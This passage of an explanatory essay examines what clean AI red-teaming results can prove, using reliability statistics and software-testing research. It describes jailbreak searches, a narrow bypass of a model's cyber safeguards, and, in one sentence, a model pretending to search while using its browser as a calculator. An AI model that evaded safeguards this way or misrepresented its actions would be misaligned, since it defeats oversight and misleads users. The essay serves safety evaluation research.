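# When unsuccessful red-teaming shows that an AI system is safe: the assumptions about coverage and smoothness

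## What a clean red-team result is used to show

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make an AI system behave badly. The name comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security later borrowed it for staged break-ins (CSET, 2025). For a language model, red-teaming mostly means writing prompts that might draw out something the developer wants to prevent, such as insults, private data or help with a cyberattack.

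If a prompt makes the system fail, the testers have an example that proves it can fail. If a test campaign finds no failure, the result is called clean, and what the testers have learned is much less obvious. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, yet people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

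A thousand tests without a failure should change a sensible person's beliefs more than two would. How much more, and which belief the tests support, depends on coverage and smoothness. Coverage is how well the tests represent or reach the inputs that a claim is about. Smoothness is the property that similar inputs get similar behaviour, so that a test of one input is evidence about others like it.

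### How testers search

The simplest method is to have people write the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. They collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without safety measures, and the workers rated about 35 per cent of their own attempts successful. The researchers called the data incomplete. The models were trained partly on Python code, yet nobody tried an attack that involved writing code, and the researchers' own informal testing had found successful types of attack that are missing from the published dataset. These gaps may be partly because about 50 of the workers produced some 80 per cent of the attempts.

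A language model can also write the test questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to generate half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent. The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply. The share of offensive replies rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions now contained the same word. The question-writer was mostly exploiting one weakness, so a clean result against a chatbot without that weakness would have covered only a narrow range of questions.

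Gradient-based search needs access to the model's internals. The tester computes which change to the input would push the output most strongly towards a chosen bad result, makes the change and repeats. The technique is part of research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has slightly changed, by deliberate search, to make a model get them wrong. Perez and colleagues avoided it because it often produces gibberish and they wanted failures that users might actually meet. That choice is sensible for a study of ordinary use, but gibberish also counts when the question is whether any failing input exists.

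### How developers and regulators cite clean results

Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. OpenAI cited offline tests, internal and external attack campaigns, and new rounds of automated red-teaming when it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards). It also describes the company's framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, under which outside evaluators' findings feed into risk assessments and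 launch decisions.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, government bodies, private organisations and the company's own staff had by then spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, SC Media reported. It produced two jailbreaks that worked for specific tasks, but no universal one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

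Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and that it had said at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak and still thought full robustness "probably impossible".

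Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend. But the clean result is consistent with the Amazon finding, because the testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak and the Amazon researchers found a narrow one. Anyone who read the clean result as "no jailbreaks" rather than "no universal jailbreaks" was relying on a claim that the tests did not support and Anthropic had not made.

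### Three conclusions that need different evidence

The failure set is all inputs on which the system behaves badly. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution is in that set. This rate depends on the distribution, so the same failure set can give a high rate for inputs from hackers and a rate near zero for inputs from schoolteachers. The test distribution is the one testers draw their inputs from, and the deployment distribution is the one inputs come from in real use.

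People use clean results to support at least three conclusions:

- Failures are rare in ordinary use. This is a claim about the failure rate under the deployment distribution. A system can have millions of failing inputs and satisfy it, provided that hardly anyone types them.
- No failing input exists. Here the claim is that the failure set is empty, and a single counterexample refutes it however odd the input.
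- An adversary will not find a failing input. This depends on the failure set and also on the adversary's skill, budget and access.

Showing that failing inputs are rare does not show that a system is safe from adversaries, since attackers look for exactly the inputs that ordinary users never type. Nor does safety require that no failing input exists, because one that is too hard to find may do no harm. Some testers therefore measure the money or effort an attack requires. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI asked how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert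 effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute has also found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so current language models are unlikely to be free of failing inputs, although finding one can become much harder.

Kaur separates the question of whether a model can produce a harmful output from questions about how often it does. The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. A clean result is informative when this ratio is far below 1. But when failures are rare enough, a model that can fail will pass a benchmark almost as often as one that cannot, so the ratio stays close to 1 and the clean result provides almost no evidence about whether the model can fail.

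Most language models sample their replies, so the same prompt can get a different answer on the next try. Each input therefore has a probability of failure instead of always passing or always failing. A prompt that fails once in a hundred tries will pass a single test 99 per cent of the time, and a hundred repeats will still miss the failure about 37 per cent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues showed their workers two replies at every turn, partly to give each attempt two chances to catch a failure. The failure rate for these models averages over the randomness of sampling as well as over inputs, and the failure set has to be defined as the inputs that fail more often than some stated probability.

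A clean result also depends on what evaluators count as bad behaviour. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier can overlook whole types of failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a study of how evaluators define and measure harmfulness, argues that inconsistent judging makes safety claims less reliable. If the judge is lenient enough, any campaign will look clean. Kaur proposes treating a harm rate as a joint property of the model, the testers' elicitation method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, rather than a property of the model alone.

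The testers' instructions also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the risk domain named in the instructions changed what testers elicited about as much as the choice of target model did. Testers may therefore find few harms in a domain because nobody asked them to look there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the absence of identified risks does not imply low risks, and lists the red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools among the factors that change the outcome.

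### A million inputs, a thousand failures

A toy case shows what coverage and smoothness each contribute. Suppose a system accepts 1,000,000 inputs, numbered so that neighbouring inputs are similar, and fails on 1,000 of them. Its replies are deterministic, and the judge makes no mistakes.

A tester draws 1,000 inputs at random. Each draw has a 0.999 chance of missing the failure set, so the chance that all of them miss is

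$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

This calculation doesn't depend on where the failures are. They might fill a single block, say from 400,001 to 401,000, or be scattered over the whole range. Either way, the tester gets a clean result about 37 per cent of the time.

If the tester instead spaces the tests evenly, at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, one of them always hits the block, because any run of 1,000 consecutive numbers contains exactly one multiple of 1,000. When failures are scattered at random, evenly spaced tests do no better than before, because each test still has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a failure.

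| Chance that 1,000 tests miss every failure | Failures in one block of 1,000 | Failures scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Tests drawn at random | about 37% | about 37% |
| Tests spaced evenly | 0% | about 37% |

The block is a failure region, a connected group of similar inputs that all fail. A tester who knows that failures come only in blocks of 1,000 or more can run the evenly spaced tests, see no failure and conclude that none exists, after trying only one input in a thousand. The 1,000 tests justify that conclusion almost entirely because of the assumption about blocks. If the block contains only 100 inputs and is placed at random, the same tests miss it 90 per cent of the time, about as often as random tests would. A clean result looks the same whether or not the assumption holds, so the tester can't use it to check the assumption.

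Here too, one of the three conclusions can be true while the others are false. Suppose that ordinary users only enter numbers up to 100,000, and that the failing block begins at 400,001. The failure rate in use is zero, but the failure set has 1,000 members. An unskilled adversary who tries 10,000 numbers at random from the full range has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing them all.

### When smoothness is needed

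Testers who sample at random from the deployment distribution can bound the failure rate without assuming smoothness. After 1,000 clean tests, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. This bound comes from the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of tests. If users of the system in the example picked their inputs at random from the whole million, its true failure rate would be 0.1 per cent, and a tester who missed all 1,000 failures would still be right about the bound. Perez and colleagues limited themselves to a claim of this kind when they wrote that a clean result is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

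Stronger claims require smoothness or an equivalent assumption. To conclude from 1,000 clean tests that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester has to assume that each result also holds for a great many untested inputs. Using the rule of three alone, the same conclusion would require three million clean tests. A claim that failures are absent also needs such an assumption, as it did with the evenly spaced tests. So does any claim that extends the results to inputs unlike those tested, such as longer conversations or another language. Similarly, Kaur says that an inference from tests to conditions outside them requires enough tests, inputs that represent deployment, and a reason to think that good behaviour extends beyond the specific prompts in the test set.

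Most red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble rather than sampling from ordinary use. If their attacks fail, milder prompts are often probably safe too, but this inference assumes that behaviour on attack prompts predicts behaviour on other prompts. Inferring safety against adversaries is harder, since an attacker who knows what the testers tried has good reason to try something different. A clean result is evidence of safety against such an attacker only if behaviour on the tested inputs carries over to the attacker's inputs, or if the red team searched at least as well as the attacker will.

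## The statistical view: a clean sample bounds a failure rate

The most cautious way to read a clean result is to assume nothing about where the failures are. If a system has failure rate $p$ under some distribution, and testers draw $n$ inputs independently from that distribution, the chance that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. This holds however the failures are arranged, so it doesn't require any assumption about smoothness.

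There is a good case for claiming only this statistical bound, because nobody knows the shape of a large language model's failure set, and a clean result won't reveal that testers have guessed it wrongly. For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that engineers cannot rely on continuity during validation, because digital systems map inputs to outputs discontinuously. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, but a program that handles the number 100 may still crash on 50. People disagree about whether neural networks are continuous like the bridge or discontinuous like the program, but the statistical calculation is valid either way.

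### Deriving the rule of three

To turn a clean result into a bound, the tester asks how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. The usual standard for "surprising" is a 5 per cent chance, which gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms, $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is where the rule of three comes from. The exact solution is $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for bounding a rate from any number of observed failures. AdvBench is a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model passes all of them, the exact bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

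The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 0.57 per cent, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of this size would find no failures. The true rate could still be zero, or anything else below the bound. The bound does not by itself imply a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below it, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death has not shown that the operation is harmless. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the death rate. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Eypasch and colleagues urged doctors in 1995 to report such bounds for complications that had not yet occurred. AI developers could do the same without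 running more tests, because they already know how many they have run.

### How far a clean sheet should move a belief

A bound exists for any number of tests, but it may be too loose to matter. Kaur therefore also calculates how strongly a clean sheet favours a safer system over a more dangerous one. If the unsafe system fails at rate $p_u$ and the safe one at rate $p_s$, the likelihood ratio is

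$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

This example assumes that $p_s$ is half of $p_u$, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 clean prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, the ratio is about 0.07, so someone who started at even odds should give the unsafe hypothesis a probability of about 7 per cent. With an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, the probability falls only to 49 per cent.

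When failures are fairly common, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. At the 1 per cent rate, an unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either system, so it favours the safer one. Kaur puts the crossover for a 520-prompt benchmark at an unsafe rate of about 1 in 750. Below that rate, one observed failure is stronger evidence than a test with none.

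Passing every test is most informative when an unsafe system is being compared with one that never fails. In that case $p_s$ is zero, so the likelihood ratio is the chance that the unsafe system passes every test. Kaur calculates this chance for different benchmark sizes. The largest of the eight test suites in the comparison, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100 questions.

| Failure rate of the unsafe system | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Chance that it passes 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
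|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

All the suites except XSTest, which has 250 prompts, are large enough for a clean result to bound the failure rate at 1 in 100. None of the eight is large enough to bound it at 1 in 1,000. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the largest suite would have to be 14 times its current size, and AdvBench 58 times. For 1 in 100,000, the factors are about 143 and 576.

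The required number of tests also depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, and 92,097 when it fails on 1 in 10,000. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean benchmark cannot even halve the odds that the model is unsafe once the unsafe failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks in categories where failures are this rare and look for other evidence, such as a search that finds failures in unsafe models far more often than in safe ones.

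These calculations use only the size of each suite and failure rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured. A suite can be large enough and still not test the right thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, which measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Showing that a new model is better than an old one is also harder than bounding one model's rate. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent requires about 3,700 prompts for each model, and none of the eight suites has that many.

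### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators encountered the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

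*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate.

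Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free run predicts about the next one. They assumed that failures come at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour, so that the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Their method was Bayesian: it starts from a prior, a distribution that represents the observer's beliefs before the test, and updates it on the result. With a prior that treats all values of $\lambda$ alike, $t_0$ hours without failure lead to the updated distribution $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of survival over this distribution gives

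$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a further million hours is about one in a thousand. An observer with no other information would need to have watched a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If a model has passed 520 prompts and the tester began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it passes another 520 is about 50 per cent.

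An observer who starts with more confidence will end with more, but that confidence comes mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million. In one of their examples, the observer must have put the chance at 46 per cent before any testing, so the test raised it by four percentage points.

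A developer's good record doesn't supply this confidence either. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ attempts so far, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten safe models in a row would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is unsafe, even if building it were just like building the others. Repairing the faults that testers find doesn't solve the problem. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each repair tends to remove a rarer fault than the last. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can give much confidence that it didn't. When a developer retrains a language model after red-teaming, the tests it passed earlier were, strictly speaking, tests of a different system.

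Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by multiplication. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible test can establish independence. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts, a hundred years of testing would probably still show none. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found many more joint failures than independence allows. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rate of a language model's own refusals by that of a separate filter.

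The statistical approach works for more modest targets. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection, and later testing supported that figure. By the formula above, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the software meets the relaxed target. This assumes that the tests represent real demands and that whatever judges the outcome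 never misses a failure.

Computing has since become much cheaper. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers could now simulate far more tests, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results mattered more than the number of tests. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

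Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one way, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an aircraft system. But they also found that testing for a very low failure rate per hour is practical only for systems that receive few inputs, and a popular chatbot receives a great many.

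### Prompts that are not independent

The formula $(1-p)^n$ requires independent tests. Random draws from real traffic meet this requirement. Hand-written tests often don't, because people often build a benchmark by paraphrasing a few dozen templates, and a model that handles one paraphrase will tend to handle the others of the same template.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

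$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Take 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57 to about 1.1 per cent. If every paraphrase in a family always got the same result, the sample would be worth just 52 prompts and the bound would be 5.6 per cent.

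Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula is only an approximation, and recommends modelling the dependence directly. But even a mild correlation weakens the finding about the eight suites. With a design effect of 1.9, a suite needs about 570 prompts to give the same bound as 299 independent prompts, and StrongREJECT (313 prompts), HarmBench (400) and AdvBench (520) all have fewer.

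This correlation within families is smoothness, and here it is a disadvantage for the tester. If similar prompts produce similar behaviour, testing one prompt reveals a lot about its neighbours, so testing those too adds little information.

Repeated sampling creates the same difficulty. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But the evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, and nobody can calculate it from the published numbers. Statisticians can at least allow for doubt about independence, as Salako and Zhao (2022) do in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent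 Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* when they derive conservative bounds from failure-free tests.

With agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, testers also have to consider what happens after a failed attempt. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and see whether it gets through. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone, before evaluators could no longer be 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1 per cent. If the agent keeps its progress, that number falls to 10.

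The same 40 results support both answers. When the chance $p$ of passing a milestone is small, the chance of finishing within $B$ attempts is roughly $Bp^4$ if the agent has to start again each time, and $(Bp)^4/24$ if it keeps its progress. The second chance grows much faster with $B$. Both answers also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test itself provides no check on it.

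### Prompts from the wrong distribution

A clean test sample limits the failure rate in deployment only if some assumption of this kind links the test distribution to the deployment distribution. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a system fails on every input in some region. The test distribution almost never reaches that region, but nearly all real use falls inside it, so the tests come out clean and the deployed system fails almost every time.

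Kaur measured how much the distributions differ in practice by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries, whether similarity was measured by their words or by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Using both benchmarks doesn't remove this difference. On two further measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, and Kaur concludes that both sample a narrow and partly redundant range of adversarial prompts.

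The distance from ordinary use isn't surprising, because the benchmarks were written to imitate attacks. Kaur stresses that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers type, but checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. A difference in wording doesn't prove a difference in failure rates, but because of that difference, anyone who applies a benchmark result to ordinary use needs to justify doing so.

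If testers can sort inputs into classes, they can calculate how much the bound weakens when the mix of classes in real use differs from the mix in testing. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, assume that the failure rate within each class stays the same. The bound then grows by a factor of at most the largest ratio between a class's share of real use and its share of the tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.1 per cent. Only six of the tests, or 0.2 per cent, come from one rare class. If that class makes up 10.2 per cent of real use, the bound rises to 4 per cent. Another 300 clean tests of the rare class would have kept it at about 0.2 per cent.

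This remedy takes little effort if the testers know what the classes are. A nuclear plant's designers can list the kinds of incident that should trigger a shutdown, but nobody has a comparable list for the uses of a chatbot. If the testers never sampled a class, the ratio is infinite and the method gives no useful bound for that class.

### Sampling what deployment will bring

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on real traffic to test their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations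 in all, from four models in the GPT-5 series.

The simulation predicted changes more accurately than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts in 7. For example, the challenging prompts drew no extremist content from any of the four models, but in real traffic its rate rose nearly 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from about 0.1 to about 2 per 100,000 replies, and reached 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The clean results were compatible with all of these rates, since detecting them would take tens of thousands of prompts, so they didn't reveal the increase.

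OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predictions of exact rates had a typical error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, though they had improved the method after the model's release. Overall, the predictions did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

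The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

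So the linking assumption remains, but the developer can now check it after each release. It holds best when people use the new model much as they used the old one. A model with new abilities will attract requests that old conversations don't contain. The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Outsiders can't sample private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data.

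Representative sampling doesn't remove the limit set by sample size. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet are even harder to find. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a bound of roughly 1 in 230,000, but Williams and colleagues claimed only about 1 in 35,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour. Their bound is weaker because they assumed their audit might need ten examples to recognise a new pattern, and they allowed for up to ten such patterns. The 1 in 35,000 figure also assumes the audit never overlooks a pattern that appears ten times.

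### One in a million, a billion times a day

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and fails on one in a million. It fails 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a higher rate takes three million clean results, as before, and the test prompts must come from the same distribution as the users' queries.

At this scale, a clean run on 520 prompts would be compatible with up to 5.7 million failures a day, even if the prompts were a perfect sample of real use. Behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 queries, the limit of OpenAI's simulation, would occur 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million queries would occur 100 times a day, and a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. To bound the average at one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean results, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic.

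Whether 1,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on what they are. If they are rude replies, a company might reasonably launch and fix the problem later. If each one gives somebody usable help with a biological weapon, even one a day is far too many, and no random sample of practical size could show that the rate is that low. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. This could measure lower failure rates with the same number of tests, if the testers have some idea of where the failures are.

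## The view that failures come in regions

Random sampling needs so many tests because it assumes nothing about where the failures are. Many software testers believe that failing inputs tend to have failing neighbours. If they are right, widely spread tests would have hit any reasonably large failure region. Most of the evidence for this belief comes from small numerical programs, where it is obvious what makes two inputs neighbours.

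### Blocks, strips and points

In 1996, Chan and colleagues sorted failures into three patterns: blocks, strips and points. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) and *Adaptive Random Testing Based on Two-Point Partitioning* (Mao, 2012) both describe programming mistakes that produce these patterns. The lines below adapt their examples to a program that takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 99.

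```
if (20 <= x && x < 30 && 50 <= y && y < 60)   // block
if (x + y > 98)                               // strip: should be > 99
if (x % 10 == 0 && y % 10 == 0)               // points
```

In the first case, the code that runs under this condition is wrong, so the program fails on a 10-by-10 block of inputs. In the second, the programmer typed the wrong threshold, so the program fails only when x and y add up to exactly 99. These failures form a diagonal strip one number wide. In the third, the faulty code runs only when both numbers are multiples of ten, so the failures are isolated points.

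Each mistake affects 100 of the 10,000 possible inputs, a failure rate of 1 per cent, so random tests are equally likely to find any of them. A tester who places 100 tests on a square grid, ten apart in each direction, from a random starting position, gets very different results.

| Pattern | Chance that 100 random tests find it | Chance that 100 grid tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 63% | 100% |
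| Strip | 63% | 10% |
| Points | 63% | 1% |

The grid always hits the block, as the evenly spaced tests did in the earlier example of a million inputs. But it usually misses the strip, which is connected but thinner than the gaps between tests. To rely on a grid of tests that turns up no failures, the tester therefore has to assume that every failure region is not only connected but also at least as wide as the gaps in every direction.

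### Failure regions in real programs

Several groups have studied where in the input space real faults cause failures. *Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988) examined failure regions in programs that decide whether to launch a missile. It found that the regions were "locally continuous" at the resolution of the scan, as quoted in *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008). A finer scan might have shown gaps.

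Ammann and Knight wanted programs to keep working despite their faults. In an earlier report (1986), they observed that faults often cause failure only in special cases, and that a program can often express the same input in many equivalent ways. They proposed running a program on several versions of an input and comparing the results, in the hope that some versions would avoid the fault. But if a small change to the input is enough to escape a failure region, testing is harder, because a test that is slightly off target will miss the region.

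The most detailed evidence is in Bishop (1993), *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*. Bishop studied 30 known defects in two Fortran programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Starting from an input that triggered each defect, he plotted 15 two-dimensional slices of the surrounding input space. All 30 defects occupied connected regions. He called them "blob" defects, though many were angular and elongated.

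Bishop's explanation treats a program as a chain of functions, each passing its result to the next. Suppose a program adds x and y and looks up the sum in a table that has wrong entries for sums between 50 and 52. Every pair of inputs with a sum in that range gets a wrong value, so the failures form a diagonal band. Later functions can hide part of the band. If the next function takes the larger of the looked-up value and another number, the error disappears wherever the other number is larger. The shape of the region therefore depends mainly on where the fault is in the program.

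This argument requires the functions before the fault to be continuous. Bishop noted that a discontinuous function can turn a single fault into many separate regions of failure. The remainder operation in the third line of code above does this, because it gives the same result for 10, 20 and 30 but a different result for 11.

He also warned that the reactor application was fairly simple and that many of the defects were large ones found during development, so they were not typical of the faults that remain in working software. This seriously weakens the evidence, because testers tend to find large regions first. Known faults will therefore make failure regions look larger than the undiscovered ones that a clean result is supposed to rule out.

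Other studies have used more varied programs. *An exploration of software faults and failure behaviour in a large population* (van der Meulen, Bishop and Villa, 2004) uses a large body of programs in C, C++, Java or Pascal. *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2013) reports that van der Meulen's group found most failure regions to be contiguous. Together, these studies make a good case that clustering is common in conventional software, but they provide much less support for any particular minimum size of failure region.

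### When clustering makes a clean run misleading

Clustered failures are harder to find if each test input is close to the last. The inputs to a reactor's shutdown program change gradually because the reactor's temperature and pressure do. Bishop simulated this with a random walk, in which each input differs from the last by a small random step.

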